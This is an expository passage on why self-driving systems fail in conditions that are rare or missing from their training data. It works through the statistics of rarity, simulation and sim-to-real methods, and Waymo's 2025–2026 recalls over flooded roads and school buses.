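m_t = s_t, if the officer's signal is visible at time t

m_t = m_(t−1), if no signal is visible

With this rule, "stop" remains in force while the lorry passes. It would also remain in force indefinitely if the officer left while out of view, so the guide needs a third line on when an unseen order lapses.

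For some traffic orders, such as a school bus's signal to stop, the rule is easy to write. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded in its stop arm, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, the American road-safety agency. An annotator can see these events and mark the frame in which they occur.

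An officer on foot may release a driver by waving, nodding or walking away. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what the car should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic, or if that person is not a police officer. Annotators cannot answer these questions from the recording. Before labelling starts, somebody has to decide how long the car should wait and whose signals it should obey.

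## Conditions the training data do not contain

Some situations are missing from the training data, or so scarce that a model learns almost nothing about them. A guide to labeling an officer's wave, for example, helps only if cars have recorded officers waving. An event may be so rare that few cars have encountered it, the roads may have changed since the recordings, or the car may be driving in a city where nobody has collected data. The car may also get into positions that careful human drivers avoid, such as halfway out of its lane. Collecting more data in the same way slowly adds examples of rare events, but it adds very few of a car halfway out of its lane and none of road layouts that don't exist yet.

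### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the root cause of automated cars' safety problem is that dangerous events are rare and that traffic, weather and roads can combine in an enormous number of ways. They use "curse of rarity" to mean that most available data carry little information about the events that matter most, so the amount of data needed rises steeply as those events become rarer.

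Suppose one frame in a million shows a critical moment, such as a child running out from behind a van. Training programs adjust a model after each batch of frames, and a batch of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing such a frame. About 99% of the adjustments would therefore be made without any example of the danger.

The other part concerns noise. Each frame suggests an adjustment to the model, and the program takes the average. Liu and Feng assume that the adjustments from ordinary frames cancel out on average, so that only critical frames push the model towards safer driving. Individually, though, the ordinary adjustments are not zero, and their scatter hides the push. Let σ²_all be the variance of the adjustment from one frame, and σ²_crit the variance when the program counts every ordinary frame as zero. Liu and Feng prove that

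σ²_all ≥ σ²_crit / ρ

where ρ is the share of critical frames. If ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger, and the program needs at least a million times as many frames to find the right direction with the same precision.

The proof assumes that ordinary and critical frames produce adjustments of the same typical size. Liu and Feng consider this realistic mainly at the beginning of training, when the model is random and gets everything wrong. Once a model handles ordinary driving, ordinary frames produce only small adjustments. If the squared size of these adjustments is a ten-thousandth of that for critical frames, the factor falls from a million to about 100, which is still large but much more manageable.

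Training only on critical frames would remove the noise, but someone has to decide which frames are critical. Crashes alone are not enough, according to Liu and Feng, because the model also has to learn from near misses. Even a recording of a crash may begin with many uneventful seconds. Developers can also generate rare scenes, but these have the same faults as other generated scenes.

Rarity affects each part of the driving software differently. Liu and Feng note that research on detecting rare classes usually deals with imbalances of about 100 to 1, while in driving the ratio can reach a million to 1. At that ratio, a detector that recognises every critical frame and wrongly flags one ordinary frame in 10,000 will raise 100 false alarms for each real event. In prediction, a tiny absolute error can be a large relative one. If a neighbouring driver swerves once in a million encounters and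 the model estimates the chance at one in 100,000, the error would hardly affect an average score, but the planner would respond to a risk ten times the real one. If the model instead underestimated the chance, the planner would be unprepared for the swerve.

### Miles without a death

Rarity also makes it hard to show that a finished system is safe. In the best-known estimate, from 2016, the American research institute RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time.

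Suppose that the fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, with a rate of p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. If each mile is an independent trial, the chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A clean record is convincing only if a fleet this deadly would have been unlikely to achieve it. For 95% confidence, the chance has to be 5% or less:

e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05

n ≥ −ln(0.05) / p = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

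If one death occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, again with 95% confidence, requires observing about 96 deaths, and a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid*, about a spring 2026 recall, reports that Waymo's data cover 170 million fully autonomous miles. A fleet with the human death rate would have a 16% chance of driving that far without a death, so even a record with no deaths would not meet the 95% confidence standard. Crashes that cause injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same mileage gives stronger evidence about them.

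The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo changed its software and operating limits several times in 2026. Miles are not fully independent either, because a single storm can put many cars with the same software in front of flooded streets on the same afternoon.

### Simulating rare events

A simulator can make rare events happen more often and then correct for having done so. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, built a system that does this for motorway driving. Let X stand for everything that varies between simulated runs, such as the weather, the starting positions and the habits of other drivers. Let P₀ be the distribution of X in ordinary traffic, and f(X) the shortest time to collision during the run. The aim is to estimate the probability of a dangerous run,

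p = P₀( f(X) ≤ γ )

where γ is the threshold for danger. The simplest method draws runs from P₀ and counts the dangerous ones. To get a typical relative error of ε, it needs about 1 / (pε²) runs. If p is 2.5 in a million and the tester accepts an error of 20%, that comes to 10 million runs.

Importance sampling draws the runs from a different distribution Q, in which danger is more common, and gives each run the weight P₀(x) / Q(x). Suppose that in ordinary traffic another car cuts in sharply in one run out of 100,000, and that the tester raises this to one in ten. Each run with a sharp cut-in then has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1, or 0.0001. If 1,000 runs produce 100 sharp cut-ins and 25 of these end in a crash, the estimate is

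p ≈ 25 × 0.0001 / 1,000 = 2.5 in a million

The typical error is again about 20%, but the tester has needed 1,000 runs instead of 10 million.

In this example, the tester knew which conditions to make more frequent. O'Kelly and colleagues' system finds them automatically. It runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous 1% to 20%, shifts Q towards the conditions in those runs, and repeats. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as simple sampling did, a far smaller gain than in the example. Real traffic has many causes of danger, and Liu and Feng point out that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables. They write that this is why most such tests cover only short scenes with a few other road users.

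Any error in the traffic model also affects the estimate, because every weight contains P₀. If sharp cut-ins actually happen once in 20,000 runs, the weights are a fifth of what they should be and the true crash probability is 12.5 in a million. More runs reduce the random error but not this one. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the result is meaningful only to the extent that P₀ can be estimated. They estimated it by training a set of models to imitate the drivers in public recordings of motorway traffic.

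Those recordings show how people drive among other people, and O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings offer no insight into how people behave around an automated car. They also contain few examples of rare behaviour, so the traffic model also suffers from the curse of rarity. An event that the model leaves out, such as a flood in a simulator without standing water, has a probability of zero under P₀, and neither reweighting nor longer simulation will produce it.

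### Why a data set ages

The KITTI recordings, published in 2012, show Karlsruhe, Germany, and its surroundings. Germany allowed electric scooters onto its roads in 2019. A detector trained only on KITTI has therefore had no examples of electric scooter riders, who stand upright like pedestrians but move at 20 km/h. If it classifies a rider as a pedestrian, the planner will predict walking speed.

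The scooter changes P(x), the distribution of images. Other changes affect P(y | x), the right answer for a given image. If a city reverses a one-way street or a new law changes who gives way, an image that used to mean "go" may now mean "wait". The right answer also varies with local customs. A flash of headlamps usually means "after you" in Britain but often means "I'm coming through" in Italy. A model trained on recordings from both countries learns a mixture of the two meanings unless it also receives the car's location, and adding more recordings from both won't separate them.

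Changes to roads add up after the training data is recorded. If a city altered 5% of its junctions every year, about 14% would differ from a three-year-old recording. A test set of the same age would show the old junctions too, so the system's score would hold steady even as its driving got worse.

Developers could discard old recordings, but they would lose examples of rare events. If a fleet records a certain kind of accident ten times a year, cutting a five-year archive to one year reduces the number of examples from 50 to ten. However, the older examples also contain old junctions and vehicles. Developers can give recent recordings more weight in training, though somebody has to judge which parts of an old scene are still valid.

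Expansion, like the passage of time, exposes cars to conditions missing from their training data, but it does so faster. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (summer 2026) reports that Waymo's fleet had quintupled and was working in 15 metropolitan areas. Some of the missing conditions, such as snow, are easy to foresee. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its cars in snow in late November. Waymo can exclude snow from its operational design domain until it has the data, but no company can exclude a change it doesn't know about.

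### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Recordings of good drivers would leave out most of what happens after a mistake, even in a city that never changed. Suppose a careful driver's distance from the middle of the lane follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres. The driver would then be 60 centimetres or more off centre in about one frame in 16,000. In some of those frames the driver has moved over on purpose, perhaps to pass a pothole, so those frames don't show how to recover from drifting.

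Because of this gap in the recordings, small errors compound in a model that learns by imitation. When O'Kelly and colleagues built their simulated drivers, plain imitation performed poorly in situations absent from the data, so they used a method that lets the model explore such situations in simulation during training.

Suppose a model makes a wrong decision with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations like those in the recordings. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that over a drive of T steps, the expected number of wrong decisions can grow with εT², compared with εT if the model never left such situations.

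The worst case explains the square. Imagine that after its first mistake the model is lost and gets every later decision wrong. A mistake at the first step then spoils all T steps, one at the second step spoils T − 1, and one at the last step spoils only that step. When ε is small, the expected number of wrong decisions is about

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1) / 2

The next table applies this to a model that makes ten decisions a second and is wrong once in 10,000 decisions on recorded scenes.

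| Length of drive | Decisions | Wrong decisions if the car recovers at once | Wrong decisions if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 200 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 60 seconds | 600 | 0.06 | 18 |

Doubling the drive from 10 to 20 seconds doubles the errors of a car that recovers from its mistakes and quadruples those of a car that doesn't. An open-loop test measures only ε, the error rate on recorded driving, so it cannot distinguish the two cars.

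The square is only an upper limit. Many driving errors are small enough for the car to correct, and if it always recovers within two seconds, the 60-second drive has about 1.2 wrong decisions instead of 18. How close a real system comes to the limit depends on how well it drives from positions that good drivers avoid, and recordings of good drivers contain the least data on those positions.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

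In April 2026, heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, exposed a fault in Waymo's robotaxis. On 4 April, an empty car had to be pulled from high water at a junction, according to WPXI (2026), which cited the San Antonio Express-News. On 20 April, another empty car entered a flooded road, and the water swept it into Salado Creek. Crews recovered it four days later.

Waymo described the second event in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The road had a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h) and the flooded section was impassable. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." Waymo defined the defect more generally, saying that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a lane that could be too deeply flooded to cross.

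On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

The restrictions were also the interim remedy. Waymo applied them through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. As the filing describes them, they changed where and when the cars drove but not how a car responded to water in front of it. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the final remedy, which Waymo was still developing.

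Restrictions of this kind depend on knowing where water will collect. On 20 May a sudden downpour flooded streets in Atlanta, and an empty Waymo car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). Waymo did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to flooding with another cause, such as a burst water main (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). By 25 May Waymo had suspended service in six American cities (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026).

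One of the Atlanta cars, carrying Journal-Constitution videographer Rachael Knudsen, got stuck three times. The first time, it drove into a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety. Later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Knudsen said that under a bridge it took the lane with more water, while cars in the other lane were getting through more easily.

### Detecting the water and stopping for it

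A car may enter a flood because it fails to detect the hazard or because it detects the hazard and chooses the wrong response. According to the San Antonio filing, the car detected possible flood water and slowed, so it did not miss the hazard entirely. But the filing's phrase "potentially untraversable" is still consistent with a perception error. A camera shows the surface of the water, not the road beneath it, so the car may have underestimated the depth.

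The planner can also go wrong when perception is right. Let q be the probability that the water is too deep, C_in the harm from entering deep water and C_stop the harm from stopping for shallow water, for instance by causing a collision from behind. Stopping is the better choice when

q > C_stop / (C_stop + C_in)

If a planner treats entering deep water as 20 times worse than a needless stop, it stops whenever it estimates the chance of deep water at above about 5%. If it treats entering as only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 33%. A car that correctly estimates a 20% chance of deep water would therefore stop under the first setting and drive in under the second. Better recordings of floods would make the estimate more accurate but would not correct how the planner weighs the two mistakes.

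The defect is limited to faster roads, which could equally fit a fault in planning or in perception. Stopping is more dangerous on those roads, so a planner might be less likely to do it, but a faster car also has less time to assess the water. At 40 mph on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a car needs about 33 metres to stop. The filing that NHTSA published does not give the car's speed or the distance at which it detected the water.

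In the filing, Waymo also left the field for the cause blank and did not state whether the training data included flooded roads, how annotators had labelled them, or whether anyone had tested the response in simulation. The case therefore shows that the system handled flooded roads wrongly, but not that missing data were the reason. In a July 2026 filing on motorway construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo named both a failure to recognise the zone and a wrong ranking of hazards as possible reasons for its cars' behaviour.

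The Atlanta events suggest that the problem went beyond the defect in the recall, since they involved a church car park rather than a fast road, and a car that entered water at normal speed without slowing. Knudsen could not know what the car had detected, but Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would improve the system's ability to detect and avoid flash floods.

During heavy rain in San Francisco on 18 November, Waymo cars blocked junctions and stopped at flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026). One stood in a flooded pedestrian crossing while other drivers went round it. If the software stopped the cars for water that others could cross, it made the opposite error to the one in San Antonio. But the Los Angeles Times describes the cars as having stalled, so the water may have stopped some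 of them. Waymo suspended its service that day and again on 23 November, before the next storms arrived.

### The dispute over edge cases

The industry uses the term "edge case" for a situation so unusual that nobody prepared the car for it. Entrepreneur reports that Waymo applies the term to incidents such as those on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people watched fireworks on the San Francisco waterfront. As the crowd went home, Waymo cars blocked junctions and held up some people for over three hours. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire.

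No collection of recordings can include everything that happens on a street, but a fleet can still be safer than the drivers it replaces. Waymo claims that its cars cause 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. People also misjudge unusual conditions. The storm that trapped a Waymo car in Atlanta also submerged several ordinary vehicles, according to FOX 5 Atlanta.

In an open letter to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote: "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" (NHTSA, 2026). The agency had documented several cases in which driverless cars drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and told developers to concentrate on fixing it immediately.

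The letter does not give the number of emergency scenes per mile. Waymo's figure does not address the letter's complaint, because a car that delays an ambulance may cause a death without appearing in any crash statistic. Waymo's claim about serious-injury crashes and NHTSA's complaint about emergency scenes could therefore both be correct.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring rarity in different ways. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event once a century. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so if the average trip were 5 miles long, its fleet would encounter the event two or three times a week. The company's operations staff would deal with it routinely, even though it is rare per frame of training data.

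Some rare events are predictable. Cities announce fireworks displays in advance, and the cars in San Antonio encountered high water twice in 16 days. A developer can stage or simulate such conditions, or keep its cars away from them. When nobody foresaw an event, the car has to detect that its input is unfamiliar.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles after numerous reports of cars passing stopped school buses. Most of these violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed a software remedy, according to The Straits Times. School buses stop on American streets every school day, and the law specifies how drivers must respond, so a shortage of recordings seems an unlikely explanation. The fault may instead be in the labels, the planning or the remedy itself.

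## Ways of reducing the gap, and what each leaves

When a driving system fails because of a known fault, engineers can repair its software directly. For mismatches they cannot list in advance, they can use broader methods that change the simulator, the images, the training or the choice of road data.

### Varying the simulator at random

When engineers don't know how slippery the road will be or what colour coat a pedestrian will wear, they can use domain randomisation, which trains the model on many possibilities instead of one guess. Before each run, the simulator draws new values for settings such as light, surface textures, camera position, tyre friction and brake delay. The model has to learn a way of driving that works for all of them, and that may also work on the road.

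Engineers still have to choose the range for each simulated parameter. Suppose the simulator draws the friction coefficient μ between 0.6 and 0.9, and the model cannot measure it. To stop from 20 m/s in every run, the model must start braking 34 metres before an obstacle. On a wet road with μ = 0.5 it needs 41 metres, so it hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s. If the engineers extend the range down to 0.4, the model learns to start braking 51 metres ahead, twice the distance it needs on a dry road with μ = 0.8.

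The problem grows with the number of settings. If the ranges for ten settings each have an independent 90% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all ten do is 35%.

Domain randomisation is cheap because it needs no real recordings. But without them, as Samak and colleagues point out, developers can't be certain that the simulated variations include real conditions or guarantee that the trained system will work in them. Kong's racing-car simulation already contained noise and delay, yet its fastest controller could not complete a lap on the real car. Randomisation can also vary only what the simulator has a setting for, so it can't vary the depth of standing water if the simulator has none.

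### Making simulated and real images alike

Domain adaptation uses real images, often without labels, to make simulated and real data more alike. One version trains a network to redraw simulated frames in the style of real ones. The simulator's labels still apply as long as the network changes only the style.

Another version leaves the images alone and aligns features, the numbers that a model computes internally from each image. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell from these numbers whether a frame is simulated or real. The detector trains to minimise

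L = L_task − λ · L_disc

where L_task is its own error on labelled simulated frames, L_disc is the discriminator's error, and λ sets how much the alignment counts. Because of the minus sign, the detector gains when the discriminator fails. It therefore learns features that look the same in both kinds of image.

Features can match overall and still be wrong for individual frames. Suppose pedestrians appear in 30% of simulated frames but 5% of real ones. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both sets, the detector will report pedestrians in 30% of each set, so at least 25% of the real frames will contain a false report. Theorists have proved more general limits of this kind.

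Samak and colleagues work in the opposite direction, redrawing each real camera frame in the simulator's style while the car is driving. They leave the driving network as it was after training in simulation. To redraw the frames, they use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. They fine-tuned it on simulated scenes and set the style with a text prompt and a sample image. The driving network for their small car had learned from about five simulated laps, or about 1,700 images.

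Samak and colleagues report that their method closed over 40% of the perceptual gap for a research car, but image-similarity scores don't reliably predict how a car will drive. They also rate the method poor at running in real time. The generator may redraw a dim figure at dusk as part of a van, and the driving network never receives the original frame.

### Calibrating the sensors and the vehicle

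Engineers can measure some differences between the simulator and the vehicle and correct for them exactly. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sim2Real-AD* when they moved a driving policy from the CARLA simulator to a Ford E-Transit van. They photographed a checkerboard to calibrate the camera, measured the camera's height with a tape measure, and took the wheelbase and steering limit from the vehicle manual. Ten minutes of test drives on a straight road gave them the settings for the speed controller. The whole calibration took about half an hour.

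The steering shows why such measurements matter. For a car with wheelbase L whose front wheels point at an angle δ, the turning radius at low speed is about

R = L / tan δ

CARLA's default car has a wheelbase of 2.875 metres and can turn its wheels by up to 70 degrees. The van has a wheelbase of 3.67 metres and a limit of 38.5 degrees. If the policy commands half the maximum angle, the simulated car turns with a radius of 4.1 metres and the van with a radius of 10.5 metres.

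Huang and colleagues therefore had the policy output a speed and a curvature, 1/R. The formula δ = arctan(L/R) converts the curvature into a steering angle for each vehicle, so a new vehicle needs new measurements but no new training. The van still can't turn more tightly than its steering allows, which is a radius of about 4.6 metres.

Calibration works best for quantities that stay the same, such as a wheelbase. It works less well for tyre friction, which may differ between the test track and the road. Engineers may also calibrate the wrong quantity. For example, if they don't know about a brake delay, they may lower the simulated friction to match the car's longer stopping distance.

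### Rebuilding recorded drives

Developers who reconstruct a street from recordings often use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a large number of soft-edged coloured blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. To find the colour C of a pixel, the program goes through the blobs along its line of sight, nearest first:

C = Σ cᵢ · αᵢ · (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. The product in brackets is the share of light that gets past the blobs in front. The program compares the rendered image with the recorded one, adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference, and repeats this for all the recorded frames.

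The result can look almost perfect from the recorded positions, but those positions leave a lot undetermined. A small grey blob 20 metres away and a slightly larger one 22 metres away can produce the same pixels. The program can tell them apart only if the camera saw them from different angles, and a car driving straight ahead gets very little change of angle on objects directly in front of it. If the simulated car then moves sideways by a distance b, a blob placed at distance Z′ instead of Z appears in the wrong place by

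f · b · |1/Z − 1/Z′|

pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 720, a shift of 30 centimetres puts the blob at 22 metres about one pixel off. A shift of 3 metres, into the next lane, puts it about ten pixels off. Errors of this size differ from blob to blob, so edges double and surfaces break up. Lidar recordings help by fixing many of the distances, but only where a pulse came back.

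More data processing cannot recover what the recording car's camera never captured. A camera passing the parked van records the van's rear and street side, but the van hides part of the pavement, including the spot where the woman steps out. If the simulated car swings wide, that part comes into view, and the reconstruction has no data for it. Other cars on the road cause a similar problem, since the recording may show only one side of each.

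Waymo (2026) describes this loss of quality in announcing its World Model, a simulator that does not depend on reconstruction. It reports that purely reconstructive methods break down visually when the simulated route is too different from the original drive. Waymo was promoting its own simulator, but Samak and colleagues list the same weakness and were not promoting it.

Reconstruction is most useful for short replays near the original path. In the *Cam2Sim* experiment, it removed three false alarms that plain CARLA had produced. It is less suited to testing an emergency swerve, which takes the car away from the path where the cameras recorded.

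### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

A generative world model is a neural network that takes the recent past and the car's next action and generates what the sensors would record next. It does not store a particular street, but its training on many other scenes lets it fill in pavement that was hidden from view with something plausible. The result may still be wrong, for example by leaving out a bicycle rack that was on the real pavement.

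Waymo built its World Model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Genie 3 had learned from a very large collection of ordinary videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data for Waymo's own sensors along with the camera images. Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

- They can feed in driving actions, for instance to see what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding.
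- They can change the layout of the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- They can describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words.

The model can also convert dashcam video into a simulated drive with lidar. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded cul-de-sac. A spokeswoman told Transport Topics (2026) that the model lets Waymo explore situations its fleet has never observed, whereas traditional simulators are limited by data collected on the road.

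"Hyper-realistic" is Waymo's own description. In the announcement, Waymo gives no measurements of realism and doesn't explain how it checks the generated scenes. It does say that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations, and that a more efficient version of the model handles longer scenes.

Developers can compare a generated scene of an ordinary street with a recording, but they have to rely on indirect checks for an elephant in the road. For example, they can test whether an animal that looks 20 metres away in the generated camera image is also 20 metres away in the generated lidar point cloud. This would catch some errors, but a single model produces both outputs and could get both wrong in the same way. Waymo could test dashcam conversion by generating lidar data from the video alone for a drive by one of its own cars, then comparing the result with the lidar data the car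 recorded.

Developers can run a similar test on rare events. They remove every recording of hail from the training data, have the model generate hail, and compare the result with the recordings they held back. A good match would be evidence that the model can generate weather that was missing from its training data. But with a model like Genie 3, it is hard to be sure that none of the original training videos contained hail, and success with hail doesn't prove that the model can generate realistic tornadoes.

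How accurate a simulated scene has to be depends on the decision it is meant to test. A car should stop for anything the size of an elephant, so mistakes in the animal's skin or gait will rarely change the test result. With flood water, the right decision depends on the depth, which the surface doesn't show. Lidar is also hard to simulate here, because smooth water can reflect the pulses away from the sensor. Ordinary video contains no lidar, so the model must have learned about it from Waymo's own drives, most of which were presumably on dry roads. To check the generated scene, someone would need to drive a sensor up to real water of known depth.

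Waymo published a simulated flood scene two months before one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. The scene shows that Waymo could generate flood water in simulation, but Waymo has not disclosed whether it had tested how its cars respond to simulated floods.

A failure in a generated scene is more useful than a pass. If the car drives into generated floodwater, engineers can look for the cause and try to reproduce the failure on a track. If the car stops, it may have reacted to something that real floodwater lacks, so it might not stop on a real road. Engineers also can't use scenes from a world model to estimate the risk per mile from floods unless they know how often cars meet them.

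### A driving policy moved from CARLA to a van

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained only in simulation drove a full-size van. The policy had learned by reinforcement learning in CARLA, where it received a perfect map of its surroundings seen from above, with separate layers for the road, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. No real sensor supplies such a map, so the researchers built one from the van's front camera:

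1. A network that had trained on Cityscapes images assigns each pixel to a class, such as road or car.
2. The program projects the pixels onto the ground, as if everything in the image were flat.
3. The policy receives the resulting map, with its own speed and the next points on the route, and requests a curvature and a speed.
4. The calibrated formulas turn these requests into commands for the van.

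Projecting onto flat ground distorts anything that stands up. If the camera is at height h, a point at distance d and height z lands on the map at

d · h / (h − z)

The van's camera is 1.7 metres up, so a point half a metre above the road and 10 metres away appears 14 metres away on the map. The program avoids much of this error for vehicles by projecting only the point where they touch the road. The maps are still crude. In 200 simulated frames, the road on the camera-based map had an IoU of 0.35 with the road on the perfect map. The IoU was below 0.01 for lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights.

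The researchers therefore trained the policy in two phases, so that it did not have to adapt to the new commands and the camera-based maps at once. It trained on the new commands with perfect maps for about a million steps, then with camera-based maps for another half a million. In the simulator, it completed 57% of its test routes with its original inputs and commands, 37% after the first phase and 27% after the second. A policy that went straight from perfect to camera-based maps, without this preparation, completed 20%. The difference between 27% and 20% is only two routes in 30, so it could easily be chance.

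On the real van, Huang and colleagues compared two policies, both trained with rewards from a vision-language model. The simpler reward compared single images with fixed phrases such as "clear road". The richer one also used several successive frames to judge hazards. Each policy attempted each task 20 times.

| Task | Richer reward | Simpler reward |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
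| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Responding to a stop sign | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Neither policy was trained on real roads. The vision-language model ran only during training, so each decision took 27 milliseconds to compute on the van. A comparable model running in the van would have taken about 580 milliseconds.

Success rates were higher on the road than in simulation because the road tasks were easier. The researchers capped the speed at 15 km/h and ran all the trials on one day, on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin. Even so, the safety driver had to intervene in four of the better policy's 20 stop-sign trials. With so few trials, the policy's true success rate on that task could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The team did not run the same scenarios in CARLA, so the experiment does not measure how much performance the policy lost in moving from simulation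 to the road.

Huang and colleagues support the method with a proof that the real score cannot fall below the simulated one by more than three terms:

J_real ≥ J_sim − C₁ε_seg − C₂ε_pid − C₃δ / (1 − γ)²

ε_seg is the error in classifying pixels, ε_pid the error in following the requested speed, and δ the mismatch between the camera-based maps in training and on the road, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants, and γ is the weight of each reward relative to the one a step earlier. The researchers used γ = 0.98, which multiplies the last term by 2,500. If the car can earn at most R per step, its total is at most 50R. If C₃ is about as large as R, a mismatch of only 2% is enough for the formula to allow a real score of zero. The proof identifies what to improve, but it does not predict how well the van will drive.

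The method also cannot make up for experience missing from the policy's training, all of which took place in one simulated town. In four other CARLA towns, the success rates of both the original and adapted policies fell to between 0% and 10%. Huang and colleagues conclude that differences in sensors and vehicles are a separate problem from differences in roads and traffic, and that their method addresses only the first. For the second, they suggest training in several towns or randomising the road layout, but they have not tested either.

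### Mixed reality and closed-loop training

Mixed-reality tests reduce the gap by simulating less, and in the experiments with the model car their outcomes matched those on the real track. But the inserted obstacles are still simulated. A real car's headlamps don't light up a virtual pedestrian, who casts a shadow on the real road only if the program draws one. Each test also needs a real car and a track and runs in real time, so developers can't run millions of them.

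Closed-loop training addresses the errors that build up when a model has only copied good drivers. The model drives in a simulator, drifts out of its lane, and receives a reward or a correction that depends on how it recovers. This gives it experience of positions that careful drivers avoid, without endangering anyone. Huang and colleagues' policy trained for about 1.5 million steps at 20 steps a second, or about 21 hours of driving.

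What the model learns depends on the reward and on the simulated traffic. When one of the policies that Huang and colleagues tested switched to camera-based maps, the share of its training drives that ended in a collision fell from 65% to 33%. But the average drive also shrank from 151 to 72 metres, and dividing the collision share by the distance gives about the same number of collisions per metre as before. The researchers attribute most of the apparent safety gain to shorter, more cautious drives. A model may also learn to exploit simulated traffic that always gives way, and more hours in the same simulator will only strengthen that habit.

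### Collecting data where the fleet fails

Road recordings capture real sensor data and the behaviour of real tyres and people, but a large fleet produces far more than anyone can label. Developers therefore select data by setting triggers, such as hard braking, a request for remote help or a disagreement between two versions of the software, and the cars save the data around each one. Annotators label the selected scenes, then the developer retrains the model and sends the new software to the fleet.

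NHTSA (2025) put Waymo's system at two million miles a week in October 2025. At that scale, even very rare events recur often enough to collect.

The triggers are better at catching failures that show in the car's own behaviour. For example, the car saves the scene when it brakes hard for a plastic bag. But if it drives calmly past something it should have stopped for, its behaviour looks normal, and someone outside the car has to report the failure. The method also can't address a kind of failure until it has happened at least once on a public road.

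Data selected by triggers also need careful weighting. If half the saved scenes with a bag in the road involve hard braking, a model trained on them without reweighting will learn that bags often require hard braking. Developers have to add uneventful encounters with bags, which the triggers did not save.

### The school-bus repair

In its recall filing, published by NHTSA, Waymo traced its cars' errors around school buses to a software update released on 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars had long included features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. The update changed how they predicted the intentions of other road users. Afterward, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on too early.

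More recordings of school buses would not necessarily have prevented this. According to Waymo, the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus when a change in prediction set off an old rule at the wrong time. Testing the whole system in a simulated bus stop might have revealed the conflict, if the simulated bus behaved in the way that triggered it. Waymo's filing does not describe how the company tested the August release.

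Waymo quickly updated its software after its cars began illegally passing school buses. It later identified an event on 22 September as the first. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the behaviour, and on 30 October a safety committee approved an unscheduled update. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer put clearing the way for other vehicles above staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

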